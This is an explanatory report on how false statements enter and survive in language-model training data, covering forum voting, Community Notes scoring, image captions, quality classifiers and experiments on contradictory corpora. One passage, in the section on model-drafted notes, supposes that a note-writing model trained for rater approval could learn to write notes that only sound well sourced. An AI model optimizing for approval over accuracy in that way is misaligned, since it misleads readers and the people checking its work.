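A false forum post stays online as long as the site does unless its author or a moderator removes it, so false posts accumulate. Other users can vote a false post down, which affects training when a developer uses scores to choose text, as OpenAI did with Reddit links for GPT-2.

In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) tested how much a comment's existing score affects its later votes, using a news site they could not name for legal reasons. According to MIT News, the site was similar to Reddit, and the experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months. The researchers randomly gave some comments an extra vote in favor and others an extra vote against, and left the rest alone. Random assignment meant that the groups of comments were equally good on average.

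A vote in favor made the next reader 32 percent more likely to vote in favor as well, and comments that started with one ended with scores 25 percent higher on average. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Problem With Online Ratings* reports that the mean score on the site was 1.9, so the gain for a typical comment was only about half a point, but that these comments were also 30 percent more likely to reach a score of 10.

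A vote against a comment had no lasting effect on average. It led to more votes against, but to even more votes in favor, apparently from people who thought the comment deserved better.

The effect appeared in comments on politics, business, and culture and society, but not in comments on economics, information technology or general news. Duncan Watts, a Microsoft researcher who was not involved in the study, asked whether the site's users were simply generous voters, in which case the asymmetry might not appear on other sites.

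Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, concluded that a high or low rating need not reflect high or low quality. The experiment did not check the comments against the facts, so it doesn't measure how often a high-scoring comment is true. It does show that part of a score has nothing to do with content. In a filter with a minimum score, that part brings the pass rates of accurate and inaccurate pages closer together. This weakens the filter but would not by itself make it favor falsehoods.

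Ordinary people can judge accuracy fairly well when asked to. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which small, politically balanced groups' ratings of headline accuracy predicted what most fact-checkers would say. Forum users, however, are not asked to judge accuracy when they vote.

Some question-and-answer sites let the person who asked a question mark one reply as the accepted answer. This is good evidence that the reply is correct if the asker can test it, for example by running a piece of code. It is weak evidence for a question about history, since the asker presumably didn't know the answer.

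### How Community Notes counts ratings

On X, formerly Twitter, volunteers can write short notes on posts they consider misleading. The program, Community Notes, began in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. According to X, a note appears publicly under the post if enough volunteers from different points of view rate it as helpful.

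A simple majority would reward whichever side turned up in larger numbers. Contributors tend to rate notes by political opponents as unhelpful, according to earlier research that *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) reviews. The program therefore tries to separate how good a note is from who likes it. Wojcik and colleagues, who developed the method at Twitter, predict the rating that rater u gives to note n as

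r̂ᵤₙ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ.

- μ is the overall mean, which is higher if people in general rate notes as helpful.
- iᵤ is the rater's intercept. It is high for people who like most notes.
- iₙ is the note's intercept, the helpfulness that remains after the other terms have explained what they can.
- fᵤ and fₙ are the viewpoint factors of the rater and the note. Their product is positive if both have the same sign and negative if they have opposite signs.

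The program infers people's viewpoints from their ratings by finding the single scale that best explains why those ratings differ. In practice, this scale corresponds closely to political left and right. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) reports that X still uses only one such scale.

The program counts "helpful" as 1 and "not helpful" as 0, and chooses all these values together to make the following sum as small as possible:

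Σ (rᵤₙ − r̂ᵤₙ)² + 0.15 (μ² + Σ iᵤ² + Σ iₙ²) + 0.03 (Σ fᵤ² + Σ fₙ²).

The first part is the prediction error. The rest penalizes large values, and it penalizes intercepts five times as heavily as viewpoint factors, so when either could explain a rating, the program mostly uses the viewpoint. A note gets the status "helpful" if iₙ is at least 0.40 and "not helpful" if it is −0.08 or lower. Notes in between get the status "needs more ratings". *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the same penalties and thresholds for the core of the system. X has since added further steps to that core.

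The table shows the values that minimize the sum for each of three invented notes, which have ten ratings apiece. The example fixes μ at 0.5, every rater's intercept at 0, and each rater's viewpoint at +1 or −1.

| Ratings | Share who said "helpful" | iₙ | fₙ | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five raters on each side, all "helpful" | 100% | 0.49 | 0.00 | Yes |
| Eight raters at +1, all "helpful"; two at −1, both "not helpful" | 80% | 0.00 | 0.50 | No |
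| Ten raters at +1, all "helpful"; none at −1 | 100% | 0.08 | 0.42 | No |

The note that only one side has seen is the interesting one. Nobody objected to it, but the program has no way to know whether the ten raters liked the note or just liked its side. Because of the unequal penalties, it puts five-sixths of their approval down to viewpoint. More raters from the same side don't help, since iₙ can never rise above 0.5/6, or about 0.083. The note needs approval from someone at −1. (The real program estimates the raters' viewpoints at the same time, so its numbers come out differently.)

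In the 2022 version, the program then compared each rater's early ratings with the provisional results. It dropped raters who had agreed with fewer than 66 percent of those results, along with some contributors whose own notes had done badly, and ran the calculation again. This filter should remove careless raters and trolls, but it could also remove someone who was right when most people were wrong.

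The scoring doesn't measure whether a note is true, so a false note would pass if both sides found it convincing, while a correct note that half the raters resented would not. The method assumes that raters on one side will reject errors that favor the other. That seems reasonable for partisan claims, but less so for misconceptions that nearly everyone shares.

Wojcik and colleagues tested the method in a survey of Twitter users. People who saw a misleading post with a note the program had selected were about 26 percent less likely to agree with the post's claim than people who saw the post alone. In an earlier wave, the reduction was 41 percent for the program's notes and 22 percent for notes chosen by an 84 percent majority. They call the program's notes "objectively informative", but they measured whether readers changed their minds, so a persuasive false note on a true post would do equally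 well.

### Accuracy, delay and coverage

The main evidence on the accuracy of Community Notes comes from medicine. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study that judged 97 percent of the notes it examined on COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate. Miller and colleagues work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, but the study they cite appeared in the medical journal *JAMA*. Notes about vaccines can link to plenty of official sources, so the figure may well be lower for breaking news.

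The notes that appear therefore seem to be good, at least on this subject, but most proposed notes never appear. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review of the program's first four years, cites a finding that 91 percent of posts with at least one proposed note never got one rated helpful. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) covers about 30,000 notes on health, of which 87.9 percent never left the status "needs more ratings". The median time from a misleading post to its first note was 10.4 hours, and the ratings took another 7.2 hours to produce a verdict.

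Posts spread less once a note appears. Miller and colleagues cite one study that found a 46 percent drop in reposts and another that found an average reduction in spread of 62 percent. A late note has much less effect on a post's total reposts. In a hypothetical case where a post already has 80 percent of its reposts when the note appears, cutting the remainder by 46 percent reduces the total by only about 9 percent.

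Deleting a false post would help a training corpus more than slowing its spread, because deletion takes the statement off the site. The study with the 62 percent figure also found that a note raises the odds that the author deletes the post by 103 percent. If 10 percent of authors would have deleted the post anyway, doubling the odds raises that share to only about 18 percent, so most of the posts stay up.

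Notes do not seem to reduce new falsehoods either. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) found no significant overall change in what users posted after a correction. The quarter of accounts with the worst records of misleading posts posted 8.3 percent more misleading content than before.

### Notes drafted by language models

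In September 2025, X began letting outside programs propose Community Notes, though people still do all the rating. Miller and colleagues report that the number of notes reaching helpful status each day has since grown by 86 percent. Their program, the Community Writer, wrote 41 percent of all notes proposed in June 2026 and 52 percent of those that reached that status. It runs on two versions of xAI's Grok model, one with extra training on Community Notes data.

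The designers trained the program to write notes that raters will find helpful. They report no independent check of whether the notes are true, and the 97 percent figure for vaccine notes is from before the programs started. A model that is good at predicting what raters like could, in principle, learn to write notes that only sound well sourced. As one safeguard against this, a separate check compares the note with screenshots of the linked pages when a post contains pictures or video.

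In a more independent test, Li and Bakker (*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, 2026) ran their own note-writing program on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 that people had written on the same posts. The program's notes reached helpful status 13.1 percent of the time, compared with 18.0 percent for the human notes. But X gave posts to such programs only after enough users had flagged them, so the human notes usually came first and collected more than twice as many ratings. The penalty on iₙ makes it harder for notes with few ratings to reach helpful status.

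The individual ratings, by contrast, favored the program's notes. Moderate raters scored them about 0.10 higher than human notes on the scale from 0 to 1. The advantage was smaller among right-leaning raters and toward both extremes. When Li and Bakker used only people who had rated every note on a post, the program's notes still had a slightly higher average intercept, 0.21 against 0.18. So people like these notes at least as much as human ones, but their ratings don't measure accuracy.

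Since February 2026, X has also had Grok draft notes that contributors then improve with suggestions. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) analyzed 19,146 versions of these notes in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*. Grok was most likely to adopt suggestions that corrected facts or added context, and the notes generally improved. Even so, they reached "helpful" status less often than notes written by people alone or by programs alone, mainly because too few people rated them. Programs can write almost any number of notes, but each note effectively needs about ten ratings from volunteers before it can appear.

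### Photo tags have almost no such process

Nobody looks for errors in photo tags, so in the model's terms a wrong tag has a very long lifetime. No one rules on whether a caption is right, and other people usually can't change it. Errors in alt-text are even less likely to be corrected, since most visitors to a page never see it.

If the owner corrects a caption, the correction may still not reach the training data. Collections such as LAION are lists of picture addresses, each with the caption that was on the page when LAION collected it. A developer who uses the list years later downloads the current picture but takes the old caption. Carlini and colleagues checked a 2018 collection of 3.3 million captioned pictures and found that 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million of the files were identical to the originals. Much of the difference is probably harmless resizing.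 But where a website has put a different picture at the same address, a correct caption has become wrong, and the list has no mechanism for fixing it.

### Does the correction get into the corpus?

Wikipedia has an advantage because a developer who takes a snapshot after a correction gets only the corrected article. But a snapshot doesn't include later corrections, and *Olmo 3* used a copy of Wikipedia that was more than two years old when the report came out. Copies of the error on other websites also remain, as in Streater's case.

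On forums and on X, the false post usually stays up and the correction appears beside it. *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025) examined 1,841 misleading posts that had received notes. In 99.4 percent of cases, a fact-checking reply preceded the note. That figure is probably too high, because a language model with 91 percent accuracy classified the replies, and the average post had about 1,200 of them. Even a low false-positive rate would produce an apparent fact-check under nearly every post. Still, many of these threads probably did contain an early correction.

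Whether a correction reaches a model depends on what the developer copies. In FlexOlmo's Reddit data, a correction survived only if it was the top-scoring reply. Community Notes are in separate public files that identify each post by number and don't include its text. A note such as "This photo is from 2015" is useless without the post it corrects, so someone would have to deliberately join the notes to the posts, which otherwise contain only the false claims. X forbids outsiders to train foundation models on its content, so SpaceXAI is best placed to do this. The use it describes for the notes is training Grok to write more of them.

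## Does filtering for quality select for truth?

Most web pages have no edit history, votes or notes to help developers judge them. Developers usually sort these pages with a *quality classifier*, a small program that scores a page from its text alone, much as CLIP filters score pictures and captions.

A filter for quality does not necessarily filter for accuracy. The survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) lists factual inaccuracies alongside grammatical errors and inconsistent formatting as low-quality data that affects a model's output. But a program can detect bad grammar from the page alone, whereas it needs the correct date to detect a wrong one.

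### Likeness to a reference set

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, describe the usual method:

1. Choose a small set of reference texts that count as good, such as Wikipedia articles or answers to questions.
2. Draw the same number of random pages from the web collection.
3. Turn each text into a list of numbers that summarizes its words or meaning.
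4. Train a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart.
5. Score every page in the collection from 0 to 1, according to how likely the classifier is to take it for a reference text.
6. Keep the pages with the highest scores.

At no point does anyone tell the classifier which texts are true. The best possible classifier would give page x the score

s(x) = p_ref(x) / [p_ref(x) + p_web(x)],

where p_ref and p_web are the frequencies of such a page in the reference set and on the web. If one kind of page makes up 4 percent of both, it scores 0.5. If another makes up 1 percent of the reference set but only 0.1 percent of the web, it scores 0.91, although it is rarer among the reference texts. A high score therefore means that a page is much more typical of the reference set than of the web.

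Two copies of an article about the Casio F-91W, one with the correct release year, 1989, and one with 1991, will get almost identical scores unless one of those numbers is much more typical of the reference texts. *CCNet* (2019), an older method, has the same limitation. It scores a page by how well a language model trained on Wikipedia predicts its text, which also measures likeness to Wikipedia.

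The formula for Reddit links also applies to quality filters. If accurate pages pass a filter with probability a and inaccurate ones with probability b, the filter raises the accurate share of a corpus only if a is greater than b.

### The GPT-3 rule

OpenAI used an early classifier of this kind for GPT-3. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained it to distinguish WebText, Wikipedia and a collection of books from unfiltered Common Crawl pages. WebText consisted of pages that Reddit users had voted for, so those votes indirectly influenced the selection of pages that nobody had posted on Reddit.

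They did not simply keep the highest scores. For each page, the program drew a random number from a Pareto distribution with parameter α = 9 and kept the page if the number was greater than 1 − s. NumPy, the software library whose function they used, gives the density of this distribution as α/(x + 1)^(α+1) for x ≥ 0. The chance that a draw exceeds some value t is the integral of the density from t upward, which is (1 + t)^−α. With t = 1 − s and α = 9, the chance of keeping a page is

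P(keep) = (2 − s)^−9.

*The Pile* (2021), an open collection of training text, used the same rule with α = 3.

| Score s | Chance of keeping the page, α = 9 (GPT-3) | Chance of keeping the page, α = 3 (*The Pile*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 42% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 30% |
| 0 | 0.2% | 12.5% |

Under the GPT-3 rule, a page with a score of 0.9 was about 16 times as likely to get into the corpus as one with a score of 0.5. The rule included a random draw so that a few pages that looked nothing like the reference texts would also get in. Brown and colleagues chose α = 9 to match the distribution of scores on WebText, and they report that the rule improved quality, measured as lower loss on a range of other texts. *The Pile* used α = 3 to yield the amount of text required. This kept 23.9 percent of pages, whereas α = 9 would have kept 6.0 percent.

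### Whose writing the filter favored

OpenAI did not release its classifier, so Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt it from the published description. They trained it on 240 million words from Wikipedia, books and the open copy of WebText, and the same amount from Common Crawl. The rebuilt classifier distinguished the two groups with 91.7 percent accuracy.

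They then scored articles from American high school newspapers. Schools in urban areas, and in areas with more expensive homes and more college graduates, got higher average scores. The individual effects were small. For example, schools in an area with 17 percentage points more college graduates scored about one point higher on average. All the school characteristics together explained only 14 percent of the variation. Subject and style mattered more. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and doubling an article's length added 9 points. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points.

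In the most relevant test, Gururangan and colleagues compared the quality scores of about 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rate as reliable with those of 7,700 articles from outlets they rate as unreliable. They found no significant difference (p = 0.085).

A result like this can simply mean that a study was too small, but that isn't a good explanation here. If the test used all 17,600 articles, a p-value of 0.085 implies that the share of articles above any given score differed by only about two percentage points between the groups. The average chance of keeping an article under the GPT-3 rule could not have differed by more than that either. For these news articles, then, a and b were almost equal. (The ratings apply to whole outlets, and an unreliable outlet also publishes plenty of correct football results, so a test that checked individual articles might find a larger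 difference.)

One possible reason is that unreliable outlets write a lot about politics, and political articles scored highest in the school newspapers.

### Scores for educational value

Many newer filters use a large language model to judge quality. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes one such filter, used to build FineWeb-Edu. Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters rated 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. The developers used 410,000 of these ratings to train a much smaller model, which then scored the whole collection of 15 trillion tokens. They kept pages that scored at least 3, which left 1.3 trillion tokens.

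They tested the small model on Llama's other 50,000 ratings, which they treated as "ground-truth". At the threshold of 3, it reached an F-score of 82 percent. That score measures how well the small model matched Llama's ratings, and nobody had checked whether the pages were accurate.

Llama's ratings could still contain some information about truth. A large model has learned that the Earth isn't flat and may well give flat-earth pages low ratings. The small model could learn to recognize such pages from those ratings because the pages share a vocabulary, but it can hardly learn the release year of every watch that way.

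Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested how much these scores depend on presentation. They instructed a language model to rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information the same, then scored both versions with three classifiers.

| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Share that passed only after rewriting |
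|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

(The paper's summary gives about 7 percent for FineWeb-Edu, but its results section gives 6.) The rewritten pages may be better for teaching, since they are presumably easier to read. But a false claim on the original page should still be in the rewritten version, which is more likely to get into a corpus. The rewriting model probably added some mistakes too, as the paper acknowledges.

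Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also had students rate 100 pages using the same criteria as the language model. The students' ratings averaged 0.77 points lower than the model's. The researchers had picked pages whose scores changed most with rewriting, so the gap on ordinary pages could be smaller.

Filters like these are now common. Llama 3, EuroLLM and SmolLM3 all used them, and *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) describes similar classifiers for Arabic. But the reference texts have changed. *DataComp-LM* (2024) compared several filtering methods and chose a classifier trained on OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers, and on Reddit explanations from ELI5, keeping the top-scoring 10 percent of pages. *MiniCPM4* (2025) used both collections too, along with textbook-style text written by a language model. With these references, a well-organized forum answer can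 score very well even if it is wrong.

### Does filtering help at all?

In 2025 and 2026, two papers questioned what quality filtering achieves. In the first, *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (originally titled *The Data-Quality Illusion*), Nait Saada and colleagues trained models with 350 million parameters on parts of RedPajama-V2, a web collection of 32 trillion tokens. They varied the reference set and the share of pages kept, but always kept enough to train a model without repeating any text.

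Stricter filtering generally raised models' scores on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren, but it did not always make them better at predicting the reference texts. With some reference sets, models trained on the most strictly filtered pages predicted those texts worse than a model trained on unfiltered pages did. The proposed explanation is that the classifier favors pages unlike the rest of the web, and so selects for only part of the reference set.

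In another experiment, they took the top fifth of the web collection as a large reference set. A model trained directly on this set was 50.1 percent accurate. When they used the set only as a reference and trained on the top 1 percent of pages by the new scores, accuracy rose to 53.8 percent. They conclude that filtering works mainly by removing bad pages. They measured benchmark scores and loss, so the study doesn't show whether the bad pages contained more false statements than the others.

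The second paper, *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026), argues that a developer with enough computing power should not filter at all. The researchers trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters on random samples of Common Crawl containing 670 million to 10 billion tokens. On the smallest sample, they compared the unfiltered text with the output of five filters, which kept 2.1 to 50.4 percent of it.

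Most of the filters helped the smallest models. Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually reached a lower loss when trained on the unfiltered sample than on any of the filtered versions. The researchers measured this loss on three other collections, including FineWeb-Edu, so these models eventually predicted even educational text better after training on the unfiltered sample.

Unfiltered text took longer to beat a standard filter when there was more data. A model with a billion parameters needed about one pass through the smallest sample and about ten through the largest. From such results, Mohri and colleagues project that training on their full Common Crawl collection of 240 trillion tokens would beat that filter at around 10^30 arithmetic operations. They estimate that the largest existing training runs used about 5 × 10^26, 2,000 times fewer, and still expect filtering to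 matter when computing power is limited.

*An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) tested the GPT-3 rule at different values of α on models with 1.3 billion parameters. It found that strict filtering could lower performance, possibly because a classifier's score stops being a good measure of quality when a developer filters too strictly by it.

The 2025 and 2026 papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Nait Saada and colleagues always had fresh text, so discarding pages did little harm. Mohri and colleagues trained repeatedly on small samples. Their strictest filter reduced 670 million tokens to about 14 million, and a model soon learns all it can from so little text.

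### How many pages contradict an exam answer?

Mohri and colleagues also briefly checked how often web pages get facts wrong. They recognize that a model would learn the wrong capital of France if enough pages named Copenhagen, but they argue that such pages are rare. To support this, they took questions from four subjects in the MMLU exam, searched Common Crawl for pages with matching keywords, and asked a language model, GPT5-mini, whether each page supported or refuted the correct answer. The table gives the average number of pages. Its last column gives the share that refuted the answer, among pages that either supported or refuted it.

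| Subject | Support | Refute | Share refuting |
|---|---|---|---|
| World religions | 5.89 | 0.00 | 0% |
| Astronomy | 2.03 | 0.14 | 6% |
| College biology | 2.67 | 0.17 | 6% |
| Medical genetics | 2.80 | 0.23 | 8% |

If these figures are right, unfiltered web pages are fairly reliable on exam subjects. But the researchers chose subjects with rare keywords to make the search easier, and people probably spread fewer falsehoods about rare technical terms than about vaccines or elections. The average can also be high even when most pages are wrong on a few questions. The researchers list factuality among the paper's limitations and accept that a model trained on everything may learn some inaccuracies.

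The check covered only unfiltered pages, so it can't show whether a filter would have removed more of the pages that refuted the answers than of the pages that supported them.

### Gibberish and false statements

Large models seem to tolerate a lot of junk. Mohri and colleagues added documents with their words in random order to the training data. A model with 330 million parameters eventually did better with these documents than without them, except at the largest amount, which was eight times the original sample. The researchers suggest that a scrambled sentence about the capital of France still has "France" and "Paris" close together.

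Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, added random tokens to the open copy of WebText and trained models the size of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on the result. The loss on clean text rose by 0.2 percent when 5 percent of the data was random, and by about 1 percent when 20 percent was random.

The effect on other tasks was less clear. Average accuracy on four text-classification tests was 71.2 percent without noise and 71.3 percent with 20 percent noise, using the simpler of two ways to read out the answers. It fell to 69.8 percent when the noise consisted mostly of a narrow range of tokens. The paper's warning of a 1.5 percent drop in accuracy seems to refer to this case. None of the tests measured whether the models' statements were true.

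Models' tolerance for noise does not show that they also tolerate 20 percent false statements. The mathematical argument by Ru and colleagues assumes that clean text and noise never begin the same way, so a model can learn to continue gibberish with gibberish and normal text with normal text. But a false statement often begins like a true one. "The atomic number of gold is" can come before 79 or 78, so the model has to divide probability between the two answers.

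In the corpus with eight true passages that give 79 and two false ones that give 78, the ideal probability of 79 stays at 0.8 however much gibberish is added. Adding ten more passages that give 78 lowers it to 0.4, even though ten passages are a negligible part of a large corpus.

### From benchmark scores to beliefs

The best argument that quality filters make models more truthful is that filtered data improves exam results. *The FineWeb Datasets* compares two models with 1.71 billion parameters, one trained on 350 billion tokens of FineWeb and the other on the same amount of FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb selected by an educational classifier. The first scored 33 percent on MMLU and 46 percent on the ARC science questions, and the second scored 37 and 57 percent. Simpler rules had already removed many duplicates and badly formatted pages from FineWeb, so the gain comes from the classifier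 alone. Both tests' questions have correct answers, so training on FineWeb-Edu did teach the model more facts, or at least made it better at picking them out.

Filtering can raise a model's exam score without making the text more accurate. Suppose a filter removes advertisements and travel pages but keeps every page about chemistry, right or wrong. A model trained on 350 billion tokens of filtered text then sees many more passages about gold than it would in the same amount of unfiltered text. If eight in ten of those passages still list gold's atomic number as 79, the ideal probability for 79 remains 0.8. But a small model that had seen too few passages to learn anything about gold will now learn that 79 is the most likely answer, and its exam score will go up. If eight in ten passages had 78 instead, the same filter would make the model more likely to learn the wrong answer.

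FineWeb-Edu's filter shifts the mix of subjects toward education, history and politics, and away from business, entertainment and travel. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) goes further and trains a classifier to find pages that resemble benchmark questions. A model can score higher on a benchmark because its training text resembles the questions, but the higher score is little evidence of how well it answers questions on subjects the benchmark doesn't cover.

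A filter could even favor an error, such as the wrong year for the Casio watch. The BBC, which repeated that year in 2011, is the most common source in the open copy of WebText, with 116,000 documents according to Gururangan and colleagues. GPT-3's classifier therefore probably learned to recognize good text partly from BBC articles. A forum reply with the correct year might read, "its 89 not 91, i emailed casio." It is short and in the first person, and both traits lowered the scores of school newspaper articles. A filter of this kind would probably keep the BBC article and drop the reply. It would probably also keep the biography of the fictitious toaster inventor, which followed Wikipedia's style.

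Quality filters may still raise the accurate share of a corpus drawn from the whole web, because spam sites with miracle cures are often badly written as well as false. The near-equal scores for reliable and unreliable news suggest that this advantage disappears when false text is professionally written. A developer could measure a particular filter's effect on accuracy by repeating the GPT5-mini check on the pages the filter keeps and on those it removes, preferably with people verifying a sample of the verdicts.

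## When a corpus contradicts itself, which version does the model prefer?

A filtered corpus can still contain both the right and the wrong release year for the Casio F-91W. A model trained on it may give one year a higher probability. Which one could depend on how common each version is, how well it is written, how simple it is, and whether it is true. On most subjects these properties coincide. For example, pages about the atomic number of gold are usually both correct and competently written. To separate the effects of these properties, researchers build small corpora in which the properties don't coincide.

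A model can retain the version it ranks lower. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, further trained four existing language models on biographies of 2,000 invented people, half of whom had two biographies that named different universities or employers. They then read each model's provisional answer layer by layer. In GPT-2 XL, the answer grew steadily more certain up to layer 40 of 48, then less certain as probability moved to competing answers. A copy trained on only one biography per person did not show this late drop in certainty. Transferring part of that copy's internal state into the model trained on both versions often switched its answer to the other version, though less often when the conflict concerned real facts.

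### The commoner version

The earlier calculation for the atomic number of gold predicts that a model will follow the majority. The best-known evidence on frequency is about how often a fact must occur before a model can recall it at all, which is a slightly different question.

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, took trivia questions such as where the poet Dante was born. For each question, they used a program to count the training documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer, here Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25 percent of the questions correctly when around 10 documents mentioned both, and more than 55 percent when around 10,000 did.

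Repeating a fact in the corpus does seem to help a model learn it. The researchers trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, once on a full web corpus and once without any of the documents relevant to a sample of questions. The second model did much worse on the questions that had many relevant documents in the full corpus. On another set of questions, people given the relevant background text did best on the rarest facts, which suggests that rare facts are not inherently harder.

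The count is crude. In a hand check of 300 documents, 33 percent contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27 percent contained something relevant. The count also covers only documents that mention the correct answer. Kandpal and colleagues did not count pages that gave Dante a different birthplace, so the study can't show that models prefer the more common of two versions.

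Later work broadly confirms the effect of repetition. *LMEnt* (2025) followed individual facts through pretraining and found that models recalled frequent ones better. But models also forgot some facts that had just occurred more than 1,000 times and learned some that had occurred ten times or fewer. Because a model may answer correctly at one point in training and incorrectly later, *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) measures recall as a function of the number of repetitions instead of looking for the moment a model learns a fact.

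*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) tests conflicts between training data and the prompt, rather than within the training data. For example, a prompt might give London as the capital of Poland. Models were more likely to give the memorized answer when the subject had appeared more often in training, although the effect varied between models. If a model has memorized a common error, it may likewise repeat that error even when retrieval adds a correct page to the prompt.

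### The better-written version

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, invented 1,000 people and gave each one two conflicting versions of their birth date, birthplace, university, major and employer. One version appeared in five texts in one style, such as a newspaper report, and the other in five texts in a different style, such as a novel. They then trained the seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on these texts and counted how often it gave the facts from each style a higher probability. If the model had no preference, each style would win 50 percent of the comparisons.

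| Styles compared | Share won by the style named first |
|---|---|
| Newspaper and novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report and novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper and social media | 60.7% |
| Good and poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Scientific report and social media | 59.1% |
| Newspaper and scientific report | 50.3% |
| Social media and novel | 50.2% |

The model only moderately favored formal and correctly spelled text, and the strength of the preference depended on the type of fact. It preferred the newspaper version to the novel version for 80 percent of birth dates but only 55 percent of employers. The result hardly changed when the test sentences were written in the style of a novel, so the model was not simply choosing the version that matched the style of the question. In Pythia, a family of open models, larger models had a stronger preference for newspapers over social media.

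Li and colleagues suggest that models favor a style if texts in that style usually agree with the rest of the data. To test this, they added further texts that supported either the newspaper facts or the novel facts about some of the people. When the support was equal, the preference for newspapers disappeared for the other people too. When nine in ten supporting texts agreed with the novels, it reversed. (The next section asks whether models can learn to trust particular sources in this way.)

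These results come from further training on invented biographies, so they may not carry over to pretraining on real pages. If they do, the preference would usually help, since newspapers are more reliable than novels. But for the Casio watch it would favor the wrong year, as a quality filter probably would.

### The flaw in pairwise tests

Many experiments on contradictory data compare the probability of the correct answer with that of one wrong answer. Krestnikov (2026) shows in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* that this comparison can make a model appear to prefer the truth when it does not.

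Suppose half the solutions in a corpus are wrong, and a model reproduces that ratio. It gives the correct answer to a problem a probability of 0.50. If there are ten possible wrong answers and the errors follow no predictable pattern, it gives each of them 0.05. The correct answer is then ten times as likely as any single wrong one, although half the model's probability still goes to wrong answers.

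The same thing happens whenever there is more than one wrong form. The log-probability difference that Churina and colleagues use would be ln(0.50/0.05), or about +2.3, which looks like a strong preference for the truth. The problem affects their own experiments less because they planted only one wrong answer for each question. The biographies that Li and colleagues used also had just two versions of each fact.

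Krestnikov's remedy is to add up all the wrong answers:

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + Σ P(falseᵢ)].

In the example, this gives 0.50 / (0.50 + 10 × 0.05) = 0.50, as it should for a model with no preference. The measure requires a complete list of possible wrong answers, which Krestnikov could compile because a program had generated all the errors.

### Correct and incorrect mathematics

The main corpus had 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, with step-by-step solutions. Each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, so a model that matched these frequencies would have a share of exactly 50 percent. Krestnikov compared two kinds of error:

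- *Random errors* replaced a step with a plausible but incorrect result. For example, 6x + 15 − 4x became 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15. On average, a problem had 12 possible wrong solutions, of which the corpus contained one.
- *Coherent errors* applied the same false rule to every problem of a type. One such rule multiplies only the first term in a bracket, so that 3(2x + 5) becomes 6x + 5.

He trained models of four sizes from scratch, with four runs for each combination of size and kind of error. In the table, "pairwise" is the percentage of problems for which the model preferred the correct solution to the one wrong solution in the corpus.

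| Parameters | Random errors, pairwise | Random errors, share | Coherent errors, share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

When the errors are random, the 86-million-parameter model gives the correct solution 59.0 percent of the probability, 9 points more than the 50 percent expected from frequency alone. In the pairwise test, the advantage over chance is 37 points, about four times as large. Training on a second corpus, in which each problem appeared only once, either right or wrong, gave almost the same share of probability, 59.4 percent.

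A small model that is bad at arithmetic spreads probability over many wrong answers, and the corrected measure counts them all, so the smaller models' low shares don't mean that they preferred errors. Krestnikov also trained models on a corpus with no wrong solutions and scored them on a list of 18 possible answers. The largest assigned 99.7 percent of the probability to the correct answer, but the smallest assigned it only 64.1 percent.

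The correct solution had no advantage over coherent errors at any model size. Its shares were slightly below 50 percent largely because the false solutions were a little shorter, which favors them. Among solutions of equal length, its share at 86 million parameters was 49.3 percent.

The difference also appeared when the models wrote out their own solutions. At 86 million parameters, models trained with random errors solved 52.8 percent of the test problems, and models trained with coherent errors solved 35.5 percent. Part of this gap comes from the splitting described above, because the correct answer can be the single most likely one even when wrong answers together have most of the probability.

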